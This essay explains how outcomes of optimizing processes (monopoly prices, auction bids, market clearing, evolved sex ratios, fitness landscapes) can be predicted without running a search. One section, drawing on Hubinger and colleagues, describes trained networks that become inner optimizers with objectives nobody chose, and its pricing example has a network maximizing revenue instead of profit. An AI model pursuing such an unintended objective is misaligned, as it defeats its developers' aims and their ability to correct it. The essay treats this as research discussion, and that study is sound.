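# Predicting What Optimizers Converge To Without Running a Search

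## What does it mean to predict an optimum without searching for it?

Optimization means selecting, from a set of permitted outcomes, one that scores well by some measure. Processes that do this, more or less strictly, produce prices, auction bids, chess moves, the bodies of animals and the internal settings of neural networks. A person can often work out where such a process will end up without running it. For example, an economist who knows a firm's costs and customers can calculate the price the firm should settle on without waiting months for its managers to experiment with discounts.

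The same possibility matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Developers train large neural networks to predict text and other records, and much of this material comes from people, companies and programs that were themselves optimizing. Researchers disagree about whether a network can predict such material well without becoming an optimizer itself.

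### Objective, optimum, search and equilibrium

An objective is the quantity that scores the possible outcomes. An optimum is an outcome that scores at least as well as every permitted alternative. In Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, a point x* solves the problem of maximizing an objective f over a set S if f(x) ≤ f(x*) for every x in S. This definition does not refer to how anyone finds x*. Search is one way to find it, or something close to it, by generating or improving candidates and using the objective to choose among them.

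Suppose a seller makes a product at a cost of 2 per unit and can set any price p from 0 to 10. Buyers take 10 − p units, and the seller earns p − 2 on each, so the profit is (p − 2)(10 − p). Profit is the objective, and the optimum is a price of 6, at which the seller sells 4 units for a profit of 16.

That answer depends on having the right objective. Standard economic theory assumes that firms maximize profit, but Osborne notes that economists also model firms that maximize sales and governments that maximize their chance of reelection. If this seller cared only about revenue, p(10 − p), the best price would be 5.

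When several parties optimize at once, economists look for an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing its own behavior alone. Suppose a second seller arrives, also with a unit cost of 2, and buyers all go to whoever is cheaper. A shared price of 6 is no longer stable, because either seller could charge 5.99 and take the whole market. The same is true of every shared price above 2. At 2, neither seller gains by changing its price, because a lower price would lose money on every unit and a higher one would lose every customer. Both sellers then make no profit, so an equilibrium need not be good for the parties in it.

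### Three routes to a price of 6

With one seller again, the plainest route is trial. The seller tries some prices and keeps the best.

| Price | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 |

A seller who starts at 3 and keeps raising the price by 1 for as long as profit rises will test 7, see profit fall, and go back to 6. This is search in the sense just defined. It requires no mathematics, only a way to score each candidate, such as a week's takings. But it can take many trials. Checking every cent from 0 to 10 means testing 1,001 prices, and a seller with ten products whose sales affect one another would face about 10^30 combinations.

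Calculus finds the same price without trying each candidate. If the seller raises the price p by a tiny amount d, it gains d on each of the 10 − p units it still sells and loses about d units of sales, each of which was worth p − 2. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel, so 10 − p = p − 2, which gives p = 6. Formally, the profit is −p² + 12p − 20, and its derivative, 12 − 2p, is zero at p = 6. Economists call this requirement, that a small change in the choice brings no gain, a first-order condition. Saylor Academy's chapter on monopoly works with quantity instead of price, because costs depend on how much the seller makes. In that version, the revenue from one more unit, 10 − 2q, equals the unit cost of 2 when q is 4, and demand then gives the price of 6.

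A zero derivative does not guarantee an optimum. Osborne gives the example of maximizing x² between −1 and 2. The derivative is zero at 0, which is the worst point in the range, and the best is the endpoint 2. The safe procedure is to compare every point where the derivative is zero, along with the endpoints. For the seller, the candidates are prices of 0, 6 and 10, with profits of −20, 16 and 0. This comparison is still a small search, but over three candidates instead of a continuum. Algebra avoids even that, because the profit can be rewritten as 16 − (p − 6)². A square is never negative, so the profit is at most 16, and it reaches 16 only at a price of 6.

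The remaining route is recall. Suppose the seller has a notebook of earlier products that faced the same demand. One cost nothing to make and had a best price of 5; another cost 4 and had a best price of 7. The new product's cost of 2 is halfway between those costs, so the seller picks the halfway price, 6. This guess is exactly right because the best price for a unit cost of c is (10 + c)/2, which is linear in c. The seller made it without knowing that formula or considering profit.

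When a trained model does the recalling, the method is called amortized optimization, which means learning a direct map from problems to solutions so that work done in training replaces work on each new problem. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) distinguishes models that still use the objective while producing an answer from "fully amortized" ones, which don't use it after training. The fully amortized kind tends to work best where solutions vary predictably with the conditions, as the notebook example shows. If demand rises to 20 − p, the best price becomes 11 and the best profit 81, but the notebook still gives 6, for a profit of 56, and the seller couldn't detect the mistake from its entries. Somebody also had to find the recorded prices first, by trial or by calculus, so recall saves effort only when similar problems recur.

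### What exactly is the prediction about?

To "predict an optimum" may mean predicting the best score, the optimal choice, how either one shifts when conditions change, or the path some process takes to the optimum. For the seller, the best score is 16 and the optimal choice is 6, and a forecaster can predict one correctly without knowing the other.

In chess, an observer can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), considers an observer too weak to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster. The observer would guess the same move for either player in any position, but can still expect Kasparov to win. Pricing problems sometimes also have a predictable result without a predictable choice. An exercise in the University of Toronto's *Examples and exercises on a profit-maximizing monopolist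 that sets a single price* describes a firm for which producing nothing and producing 50 units are both optimal. Profit is zero either way, so someone could forecast it correctly without knowing how much the firm will produce.

The reverse also happens. Impose a flat tax of 5 on the seller in the running example. Profit drops to 11, but the price stays at 6, because the tax does not alter what one more unit costs to make. Somebody who had never heard of the tax would predict the price correctly and the profit wrongly. (A tax above 16 would be another matter, if the seller could escape it by closing.)

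A change in an optimum can be easier to predict than the optimum itself. Since the best price is (10 + c)/2, a cost increase of 1 raises it by 0.50. The envelope theorem gives a shortcut for predicting changes in the best score. Osborne shows that, for a small change in conditions, the best score changes by the direct effect alone, as if the choice stayed fixed. This follows from the first-order condition, which implies that small adjustments of the choice near the optimum gain almost nothing. The seller sells 4 units, so a cost increase of 0.10 should reduce profit by about 0.40. The exact reduction, after the seller has reset the price, is 0.3975. An outsider could make the 0.40 estimate from the sales volume alone, without knowing the demand curve.

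The path an optimizer takes, unlike the optimum, depends on the process as well as the problem. Suppose the seller starts at a price of 3 and each week changes it by k times the slope of the profit curve, 12 − 2p. With k = 1/4, the price goes to 4.5, then 5.25, then about 5.63, and approaches 6. With k = 1/2, it reaches 6 in one step. With k = 1, it jumps to 9, then back to 3, and keeps alternating between the two. The objective and the optimum are the same in all three cases. Setting the derivative to zero gives the price at which the seller would stop adjusting, but doesn't show whether the seller ever reaches it.

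Economists encountered this problem long ago when studying whole markets. Negishi's survey *Stability of a Competitive Economy* credits Paul Samuelson with observing that nobody can judge an economy's stability without analyzing how it adjusts, and adds that different adjustment processes have different stability properties.

Some games have convergence problems that a better step size can't fix. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) studied deterministic, continuous rules by which players revise their strategies, requiring only that a rule leave players in place once they reach an equilibrium. They counted a rule as convergent if some continuous quantity always falls while the players are away from equilibrium and stays constant across each connected set of equilibria. They found a two-player game, with three options for each player,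 in which no such rule converges in this sense. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, and the proof relies on the hole in the middle.

The game is a special one. For games whose equilibria are isolated points, the same work constructs a rule that does converge, but the rule starts from an equilibrium already computed and steers the players straight toward it. Random jumping also gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium eventually, but it takes exponentially long. So a forecast that players will be at equilibrium depends on both a calculation about the endpoint and a separate assumption that the way they actually adjust will get them there in the time available.

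### When the forecaster is a neural network

In machine learning, a predictor is a system trained to assign high probability to what comes next in its data. Suppose a neural network is trained on a long file of sales records, each giving a unit cost, a demand curve and the price that a competent seller charged. When the network reaches a record with a cost of 2 and demand of 10 − p, its prediction is better the more probability it puts on a price of 6. The training process, usually gradient descent, makes many small changes to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, each intended to make the correct continuation more probable. This process is a search whose objective is accurate prediction, and alignment researchers call it the base optimizer.

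We still don't know how the network arrives at 6. In one forward pass, a single run from input to output, it might compare the profits from several prices, compute (10 + c)/2, or interpolate between cases from its training. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that describing a language model as just a next-token predictor confuses the task that shaped it with the mechanism inside it.

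A trained network that itself runs an optimization process is called an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the second name and reserves it for networks that search internally using an objective they explicitly represent. Other researchers dispute this definition. Under it, good results are not enough to make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the person who designed it did the optimizing.

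The claim at issue is that a network must optimize to predict an optimizer's output well. Hubinger and colleagues raise the possibility that predicting human behavior requires a process similar to human judgment, and Yudkowsky asks in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) whether the difficulty of predicting internet text stops at human intelligence. But a network that had learned the pricing formula derived by calculus, or memorized the notebook, could predict these sellers without searching through prices.

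How serious the doubt is depends on whether the outcome has a compact characterization, a short description from which somebody can work it out with little effort. The seller's profit curve is smooth with a single peak, its optimum has a closed form (a fixed formula that gives the answer directly from the inputs), and near-identical cases are easy to find. A new mathematical proof may have neither a formula nor a close precedent.

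Alignment researchers care about the answer because developers choose the base optimizer's objective but do not directly choose an inner optimizer's. Training keeps whatever internal objective worked on the training examples, and several objectives may fit those examples equally well. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would behave the same in those mazes either way.

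The same problem can arise for the seller. Suppose developers reward a network for setting profitable prices, and every product in training costs nothing to make. Profit then equals revenue, so a network that maximizes revenue gets the highest possible reward by charging 5. Given a product with a unit cost of 2, it still charges 5, although the most profitable price is 6. A network that had memorized "5" would make the same mistake, but the two networks behave differently when demand rises to 20 − p. The memorizing network stays at 5, while the optimizing one finds the new revenue-maximizing price of 10, competently pursuing an objective that nobody chose. This does little damage in pricing, but the internal objectives of far more capable systems might lead them to extreme actions their developers never intended. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this argument assumes internal search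 is enough to expect a coherent objective, and say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

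## How do economists predict bids and prices without simulating the bidders?

The single seller's best price depended only on its cost and its customers. A bidder at an auction has a harder problem, because the best bid depends on what rivals will bid, and their best bids depend on everyone else's. In simple cases, economists can solve this without simulating bidders who respond to one another until the bids settle. They look for a bidding rule that would be best for each bidder if everybody else followed it too, and they can often find it by taking one derivative.

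### Bids from a first-order condition

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose there are n bidders, and each knows what the object is worth to them (their value) but not the others' values. The values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. A bidder with value v who wins with a bid of b gains v − b, and a loser gains nothing. Since bidding v would guarantee a gain of zero, bidders "shade" their bids below v, accepting a lower chance of winning in return for a larger gain if they win.

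An equilibrium here is a set of rules for turning values into bids. In the standard definition of a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each bidder's bid maximizes their expected gain, given the other bidders' rules and the distribution of values (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026, *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*).

To find one, suppose all the rivals use the same rule β, under which a higher value means a higher bid. Choosing a bid then amounts to choosing a value z to imitate, and bidding β(z). That bid wins if all n − 1 rivals have values below z, which happens with probability z^(n−1). So the bidder chooses z to maximize

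(v − β(z)) · z^(n−1).

If β is an equilibrium, the bidder can do no better than to imitate their own value, so the derivative must be zero at z = v. There, the benefit of a slightly higher chance of winning equals the increase in the expected payment:

(n − 1)v^(n−1) = d/dv [β(v) · v^(n−1)].

Integrating both sides from 0 gives β(v) · v^(n−1) = v^n · (n − 1)/n, and therefore

β(v) = v(n − 1)/n.

A zero derivative does not guarantee a maximum, so we also check the slope on either side of v. Substituting the formula back into the bidder's problem gives a slope with respect to z of (n − 1)z^(n−2)(v − z). This is positive below v and negative above it, so the bidder does best by choosing z = v, which means bidding according to their true value. Trivedi and colleagues note that when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, this kind of auction has only one equilibrium, and the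 object always goes to the bidder who values it most.

With two bidders, each bids half their value. Someone with a value of 0.6 bids 0.30, wins with probability 0.6 and expects to gain 0.18. Bidding 0.20 or 0.40 would reduce the expected gain to 0.16. With five bidders, the same person bids 0.48. The highest of n values averages n/(n + 1), and the bidder who holds it bids (n − 1)/n of it, so the seller's expected revenue is (n − 1)/(n + 1). This is 1/3 with two bidders and 2/3 with five.

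### Revenue without the bids

The seller could instead run a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder then does best by bidding their true value, whatever the others do, because their bid affects only whether they win, not the price they pay. Revenue is therefore the second-highest value, which also averages (n − 1)/(n + 1).

*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) explains that William Vickrey showed a seller can expect the same average profit from all the standard auctions if bidders are symmetric, have independent private values, and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions*, credit this revenue equivalence theorem to Vickrey's 1961 work and to 1981 papers by Roger Myerson and by John Riley and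 William Samuelson.

The proof finds what bidders pay on average without solving for their bids. Take any auction whose equilibrium gives the object to the bidder with the highest value and leaves a bidder with a value of 0 with no expected gain. By the envelope theorem, a small increase in a bidder's value raises their expected gain only through its direct effect, at a rate equal to their probability of winning, v^(n−1). Adding up these increases from 0 to v gives an expected gain of v^n/n. The bidder wins an object worth v to them with probability v^(n−1), so they receive v^n in value on average. Subtracting their expected gain leaves an average payment of v^n · (n − 1)/n. Averaging this over all values and multiplying by n bidders gives the seller's average revenue, which is again (n − 1)/(n + 1).

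Economists can also work backward from expected payments to bids. In an all-pay auction, losers pay their bids too, so each bid must equal the bidder's expected payment. With two bidders, that is v²/2 for a bidder with value v, so someone with a value of 0.6 bids 0.18. In the first-price auction, the same person bid 0.30 but paid it only 60% of the time, giving the same expected payment of 0.18.

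The result depends on its assumptions. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* summarizes later work showing that first-price auctions earn the seller the most of the standard types when bidders dislike risk. Ascending auctions earn the most when one bidder's optimism about the object makes the others more likely to be optimistic too.

### Predicting only the direction of change

Sometimes a forecaster knows too little to calculate an optimum but can still tell which way it will move. Economists call this comparative statics. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon, 1994) gives general conditions for it. For a single choice, such as a price, the main condition is roughly that if a higher choice is better than a lower one under the old circumstances, it must also be better under the new ones. The decision-maker then has no reason to choose a lower value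 than before. When several choices are linked, there is a further condition that raising one never makes raising another less attractive. Neither condition requires a smooth objective or a derivative.

When a seller's unit cost goes up, the most profitable price cannot fall. Raising the price still drives away some customers, but each lost sale now loses the seller less profit, because the sale would have cost more to supply. Any price increase that would have raised profit before the cost went up therefore still does. This holds for any demand curve that slopes downward, even one with jumps that nobody could write as a formula.

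The same reasoning supports the auction derivation's assumption that bidders with higher values bid more. A higher bid wins at least as often, and winning is worth more to a bidder with a higher value, so that bidder never has a reason to bid less than someone with a lower value, no matter how the rivals behave.

The condition fails in some ordinary cases. Suppose the seller with a unit cost of 2 and demand of 10 − p gains ten new customers, each willing to pay at most 4 for one unit. The best price drops from 6 to 4, where profit is 32, compared with 16 at a price of 6. Demand has not fallen at any price, so a forecaster who assumed that more demand means higher prices would have wrongly predicted an increase.

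### Where a market clears

With many buyers and sellers, economists usually predict the price from the clearing condition that buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell at the equilibrium price. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, tested this prediction on classes of students.

In the first test, 11 buyers each received a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of a fictitious good. The cards ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents. Eleven sellers received cards covering the same range, showing the least they could accept. At $2.50, eight sellers would sell but only four buyers would buy. At $2.00, six would sell and six would buy, so the predicted outcome is six trades at $2.00. None of the traders could work this out, because each saw only one card. The cards also allowed a different outcome. Smith points out that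 each buyer could have traded with the seller whose card showed the same price, making 11 trades that gained nobody anything.

Trading took place in periods of five to ten minutes. Anyone could call out a bid or an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. A pair who traded dropped out until the next period, when everyone started again with the same card. The average prices in five of the tests were:

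| Test | Predicted price | First period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $1.80 | $2.03 |
| 6A | $10.75 | $5.29 | $10.90 |
| 7 | $3.40 | $2.12 | $3.34 |
| 4A | $3.10 | $3.53 | $3.32 |
| 8A | $2.25 | $2.50 | $2.12 |

The prediction failed in the last two rows. In test 4A every seller's card read $3.10, so the predicted price left sellers with no profit, and they held out for about 20 cents more. Smith later repeated this design with cash payments, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. In test 8A only sellers could call out prices. Some buyers overpaid in the first period and then refused high offers, and prices stayed below the prediction until Smith let buyers make bids as well. The clearing condition doesn't include who can call out prices or whether people will bother to trade for no profit.

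The main finding has held up well. Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive Market Behavior*, ran 104 such markets with more than 1,700 people and found that the markets converged to equilibrium after a few periods. Early prices tended to favor buyers, which the clearing condition does not predict.

### Traders who bid at random

Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder found that much of Smith's result holds even when the traders, unlike his students, are not trying to make a profit. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls how the finding came out of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Six buyers and six sellers, mostly MBA students, traded over a computer network in a market with a predicted price of $82 to $86, and their prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and challenged their teachers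 to write one too.

The teachers' program was a single line. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between 0 and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn or maximize. Twelve copies still brought prices near the predicted level and captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

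They published the work in 1993, calling the programs "zero-intelligence" traders. It covered five markets, each with human traders, random traders forbidden to trade at a loss, and random traders with no such limit. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* reproduces the average efficiency of each, meaning the percentage of the possible gains that the traders achieved:

| Market | Human | Random, no losses | Random, losses allowed |
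|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 76.7 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 90.2 | 97.1 | 86.0 |

The explanation is mostly statistical. Buyers with high values bid higher on average, so they tend to trade early, as do sellers with low costs. As they leave, the range of prices at which the remaining traders can deal without a loss narrows toward the equilibrium price. The market as a whole performs something close to a search. The traders generate candidate prices, and the ban on losses, along with the matching of high bids to low asks, eliminates most of the bad ones.

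Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute both the result and its interpretation. In their simulations of the random traders, prices within a period had a median standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. The random traders' prices narrow during a period but return to their full range at the start of the next. A model in which traders estimate their chances from past bids and choose accordingly had a median of 1.74, almost the same as people. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten had raised a related objection, that the random traders' average price comes close to equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves are about equally steep.

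Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's view that the ban on losses is discipline imposed by the market. They point out that a real exchange couldn't enforce such a rule because it doesn't have access to its customers' valuations of the goods, so the ban describes how traders behave. The table supports them, since market 4 loses half its gains when the ban is removed.

The efficiency result withstands these objections better than the claim about prices, but it also has limits. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced it and found that it depends on a detail of the trading rules that others had overlooked. Sunder also describes a simple mathematical version in which efficiency falls to about 80% when the market contains unlimited numbers of traders who should not trade. Still, refusing to lose money takes much less calculation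 than finding the most profitable bid, and in these markets it was nearly enough for full efficiency. Someone can therefore predict the outcome by counting cards without copying any calculation the traders perform.

### People bid too much

Bidders in sealed-bid auctions have less to guide them, because they can't see rivals' bids before committing to their own. Starting with experiments that James Cox, Bruce Roberson and Vernon Smith published in 1982, economists have repeatedly found that people in first-price auctions bid more than v(n − 1)/n. People also differ in how far below their value they bid. If everyone followed the formula, the person with the highest value would always win. This happened in 88% of first-price auctions in the 1982 experiments and in 82% of those that Kagel and Levin ran.

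Theory also predicts that a first-price auction will produce the same results as a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, and that a second-price auction will produce the same results as an ascending one. Kagel and Levin report that the formats in each pair produce systematically different results in the laboratory.

The usual explanation for high bids is risk aversion. A risk-averse bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. If two bidders' satisfaction rises with the square root of their gain, the derivation gives bids of two-thirds of value instead of half, so the person with a value of 0.6 bids 0.40. But overbidding persisted when Cox, Smith and Walker paid people in lottery tickets, a method meant to make risk-averse people bid as if they were risk-neutral. The bids in Kagel and Levin's third-price auctions are even harder to explain this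 way. The winner pays the third-highest bid, so the equilibrium is to bid more than one's value and gamble that the price will be below it. Risk aversion should make people bid less than this equilibrium, but the participants bid more.

The economist Glenn Harrison argued in 1989 that people have little reason to get their bids exactly right. In the example with two bidders, bidding 0.40 instead of 0.30 against a rival who follows the formula reduces the expected gain only from 0.18 to 0.16. This helps to explain why people make errors, but not why they tend to bid too high, since a bid of 0.20 reduces the expected gain by the same amount.

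Feedback may explain why bidders err by bidding too high. Laboratory auctions commonly reveal only the winning bid, so losers learn when they could have won at a profit, but winners never learn how much they overpaid. Experimenters tested this explanation by having people bid against computerized rivals in 100 auctions, with the same value each time, and varying the feedback after each auction. They concluded that the usual feedback could produce the overbidding. Other researchers suggest that people overbid because they misjudge their chances of winning.

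The evidence doesn't establish a single cause of overbidding, and the amount of overbidding varies. In one set of auctions with more than three bidders, those with high values, who usually determine the outcome, bid about what the risk-neutral formula predicts. The formula is a good starting point for a forecast, but its predictions are probably too low, and correcting them requires data on how people actually bid.

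### When the bidders differ

The derivation of v(n − 1)/n needed only one unknown rule, because every bidder was in the same position. Suppose instead that bidder 1's value lies between 0 and 1 and bidder 2's between 0 and 2. Let φ₁(b) and φ₂(b) be the values at which each of them would bid b. The two first-order conditions are then

φ₂(b) = (φ₁(b) − b) · φ₂′(b) and φ₁(b) = (φ₂(b) − b) · φ₁′(b).

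Each equation contains both unknown bidding rules, so the equations have to be solved together. Economists have a closed-form solution for this pair, but not for most combinations of distributions. Revenue equivalence also no longer holds, because its proof relies on the bidder with the highest value winning, and that bidder may lose when bidders shade their bids by different amounts.

Economists then return to iteration. Trivedi and colleagues did so for a hypothetical market in which AI models bid for the right to answer users' prompts. Using scored answers to more than 30,000 prompts, they calculated each model's value for a prompt as its estimated chance of answering correctly minus its cost. The 110 models differ in size and specialty, so their values follow different distributions. A solver, rather than the language models, computed the bids by fictitious play, in which simulated bidders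 repeatedly adjust their strategies toward the best response to their rivals' play. The solver worked on a grid of possible values and bids, separately for each of 20 groups of similar prompts.

Such an auction can have more than one equilibrium, so they solved it twice, looking once for a typical equilibrium and once for a bad one. To find the bad one, they let bidders choose whichever nearly optimal response most harmed the overall result. The auctions achieved 99.2% of the total value of a perfect assignment of prompts in the typical equilibrium and 98.8% in the bad one. Auctions among small groups of models could do worse. When one strong general-purpose model faced three weaker, narrower ones, the winner bid on average 29.1% below its value, and the bad equilibrium lost 5.1% of the possible value.

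Even without a formula for the bids, economists can predict something about the outcome before running the solver. Earlier theorists proved that if nobody bids above their value, every equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Trivedi and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for markets in which several bidders usually have high values, because competition among them limits shading. This guarantee depends only on the distribution of values. For the full market it is 79.9%, well below the 99.2% that the solver found.

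## How do biologists predict what evolution converges on?

Natural selection is a search that nobody designed. Mutation keeps producing variants of an organism, and those that leave more descendants become more common. The objective is fitness, meaning how well a variant reproduces compared with its rivals. Repeating the search could take thousands of generations, so biologists often reason as economists do about auctions and look for a trait that no alternative could beat once the whole population has it.

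### Why males are about as common as females

Most species produce roughly equal numbers of males and females, and Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and each female has 4 young. Each of the 320 young has a father, so the males average 16 young, four times the females' average. A mother who has mostly sons can therefore expect more grandchildren, and any inherited tendency to have sons spreads. As males become more common their advantage shrinks, and it disappears when the two sexes are equally common. If males start out in the majority, mothers who have mostly daughters can expect more grandchildren instead.

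Hamilton (1967) notes in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* that the argument still works if a few males do most of the mating, or if one sex dies younger for reasons unrelated to the genes that set the ratio. More precisely, parents end up putting equal total effort into sons and daughters. If a son took twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, the population would settle at one son for every two daughters.

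The prediction of an equal sex ratio applies to the population as a whole. It leaves the makeup of any one family open, because once the sexes are equally common, a mother of ten sons has the same expected number of grandchildren as a mother of ten daughters. The predicted ratio is also not the best one for the population, which could grow faster with fewer males. In one group of bark beetles, a successful male mates with up to eight females. Hamilton reports that these species still produce the sexes in equal numbers, and that many males die without attracting a mate.

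Counting grandchildren works for most genes, but a gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so daughters do nothing to spread it. Hamilton calculated what would happen if one male in 1,000 carried a Y chromosome that produced only sons, in a population where each female had two offspring. The mutant Y spreads until, in the 15th generation, the expected number of females falls below one and the population dies out.

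### Wasps whose sons compete with their brothers

Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In many small insects, they compete only with close neighbors. Suppose n female wasps lay equal numbers of eggs on one host, such as a fly pupa. The young mate with one another there, and then only the daughters leave to find new hosts. A mother's sons compete partly with their brothers, so each extra son adds fewer grandchildren.

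Let x be the fraction of sons among one mother's eggs and y the fraction among everyone else's. Her fitness depends on her own daughters, 1 − x, and on how many of all the daughters on the host her sons fertilize. It is proportional to

(1 − x) + x · [n − x − (n − 1)y] / [x + (n − 1)y].

If y is an equilibrium, the derivative with respect to x must be zero at x = y. This gives −1 + (1 − y)/y − 1/(ny) = 0, and therefore

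y = (n − 1)/(2n).

| Females sharing a host | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted fraction of sons | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.469 |

The formula's result of zero for a lone female means just enough sons to fertilize their sisters. For two females with 20 eggs each, the formula gives 5 sons and 15 daughters. If both follow it, each scores 30, counting her own daughters and the daughters her sons fertilize. If one switched to 4 or 6 sons while the other kept to 5, her score would fall to about 29.8.

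The formula applies when the mother's genes control the ratio. Hamilton could not find a general formula for the case where genes on the father's X chromosome control it, so he used computer simulation. For two females, the best fraction of sons in the simulation was between 0.070 and 0.072. Hamilton did not know whether the figure for three females would be higher or lower.

The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* fits the theory's assumptions well. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, the males cannot fly, and they compete for mates near the host, while the females usually mate once and then disperse. Hamilton lists a typical brood as 2 males and 19 females. Mothers can control the ratio because fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons. In this wasp and many other species, females produce a larger fraction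 of sons as more of them share a host, as the theory predicts. *Nasonia* females adjust the ratio mainly in response to eggs that others have already laid, and less in response to the other females.

Predictions of the exact sex ratio are less accurate than predictions of the direction in which it changes. In *The Comparative Biology of Genetic Variation for Conditional Sex Ratio Behavior*, Orzack, Parker and Gladstone (1991) used genetic markers to track individual *Nasonia* females in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The 12 strains they compared, all from one natural population, produced significantly different sex ratios at every group size. If one ratio is best at each size, most of those strains must have been producing some other ratio.

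Some of the deviations have known causes. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains that inbreeding makes wasp mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, which shifts the best ratio further toward daughters. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022), in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, attribute some broods with too many males to mothers who lack the sperm to make daughters. Other deviations are harder to explain. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* discusses species that still produce very few sons when many females share a patch, although the formula predicts that nearly half the offspring will be male.

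### Strategies that no mutant can invade

Hamilton called the equilibrium ratio "unbeatable." In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price refined the idea into the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone has it. Let E(A, B) be the payoff to strategy A against strategy B. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

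- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so that T does worse against the common strategy; or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so that T does equally well while it is rare but loses ground as it spreads.

An ordinary equilibrium requires only that T do no better than S against S, so it could allow T to drift in.

The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals compete for a resource worth V = 2. Hawks fight until one wins and the other loses C = 4 through injury. Doves make a display but retreat from a fight. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, for an average of −1, while two doves average 1 each.

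| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A lone hawk among doves gets 2 while the doves get 1, so hawks spread. A lone dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks get −1, so doves spread. If a fraction p of opponents are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 3p and a dove 1 − p. The two averages are equal at p = 1/2, which is V/C. To check stability, suppose the population plays hawk with some other frequency q. A mutant that plays hawk half the time outscores the population by 2(q − 1/2)², which is always positive.

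At the stable mix, every animal gets an average payoff of 0.5, half of what each would get if all were doves. The result is the same whether each animal fights half the time or half of the animals always fight. To apply the model to a real species, a biologist has to measure V and C in units of reproduction, which is much harder than counting wasps.

### Landscapes with more than one peak

A sex ratio is a single number that selection can adjust in small steps, but many traits depend on several genes whose effects interact. Biologists picture these cases as a fitness landscape, an idea from Sewall Wright in 1932. Each genotype's height is its fitness, and its neighbors are the genotypes one mutation away. A peak is a genotype that is fitter than all its neighbors.

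Suppose an organism has a fitness of 1.0 with neither of two mutations, 0.9 with either one alone, and 1.2 with both. Selection removes each single mutant, so the population can stay at 1.0 indefinitely with a higher peak two steps away. Somebody who knew only the best genotype would make the wrong forecast. (Even on a landscape with one peak, the climb can take impractically many steps.)

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, measured a small landscape completely. They studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic cefotaxime. Together, the mutations increase resistance to the drug about 100,000-fold. The researchers built all 32 combinations and measured how resistant bacteria with each one were to cefotaxime.

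Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. In 102 of these, at least one step fails to increase resistance, so selection would not carry the population along that path. Of the remaining 18 paths, just four would account for half of all runs if every helpful mutation were equally likely to spread, or just two if mutations with larger benefits were more likely to spread.

The restriction arises because a mutation's effect depends on which others are present. The mutation M182T has no measurable benefit on its own, but it increases resistance about 23-fold in bacteria that already have the mutation G238S. G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying the drug but less stable, and M182T restores the stability.

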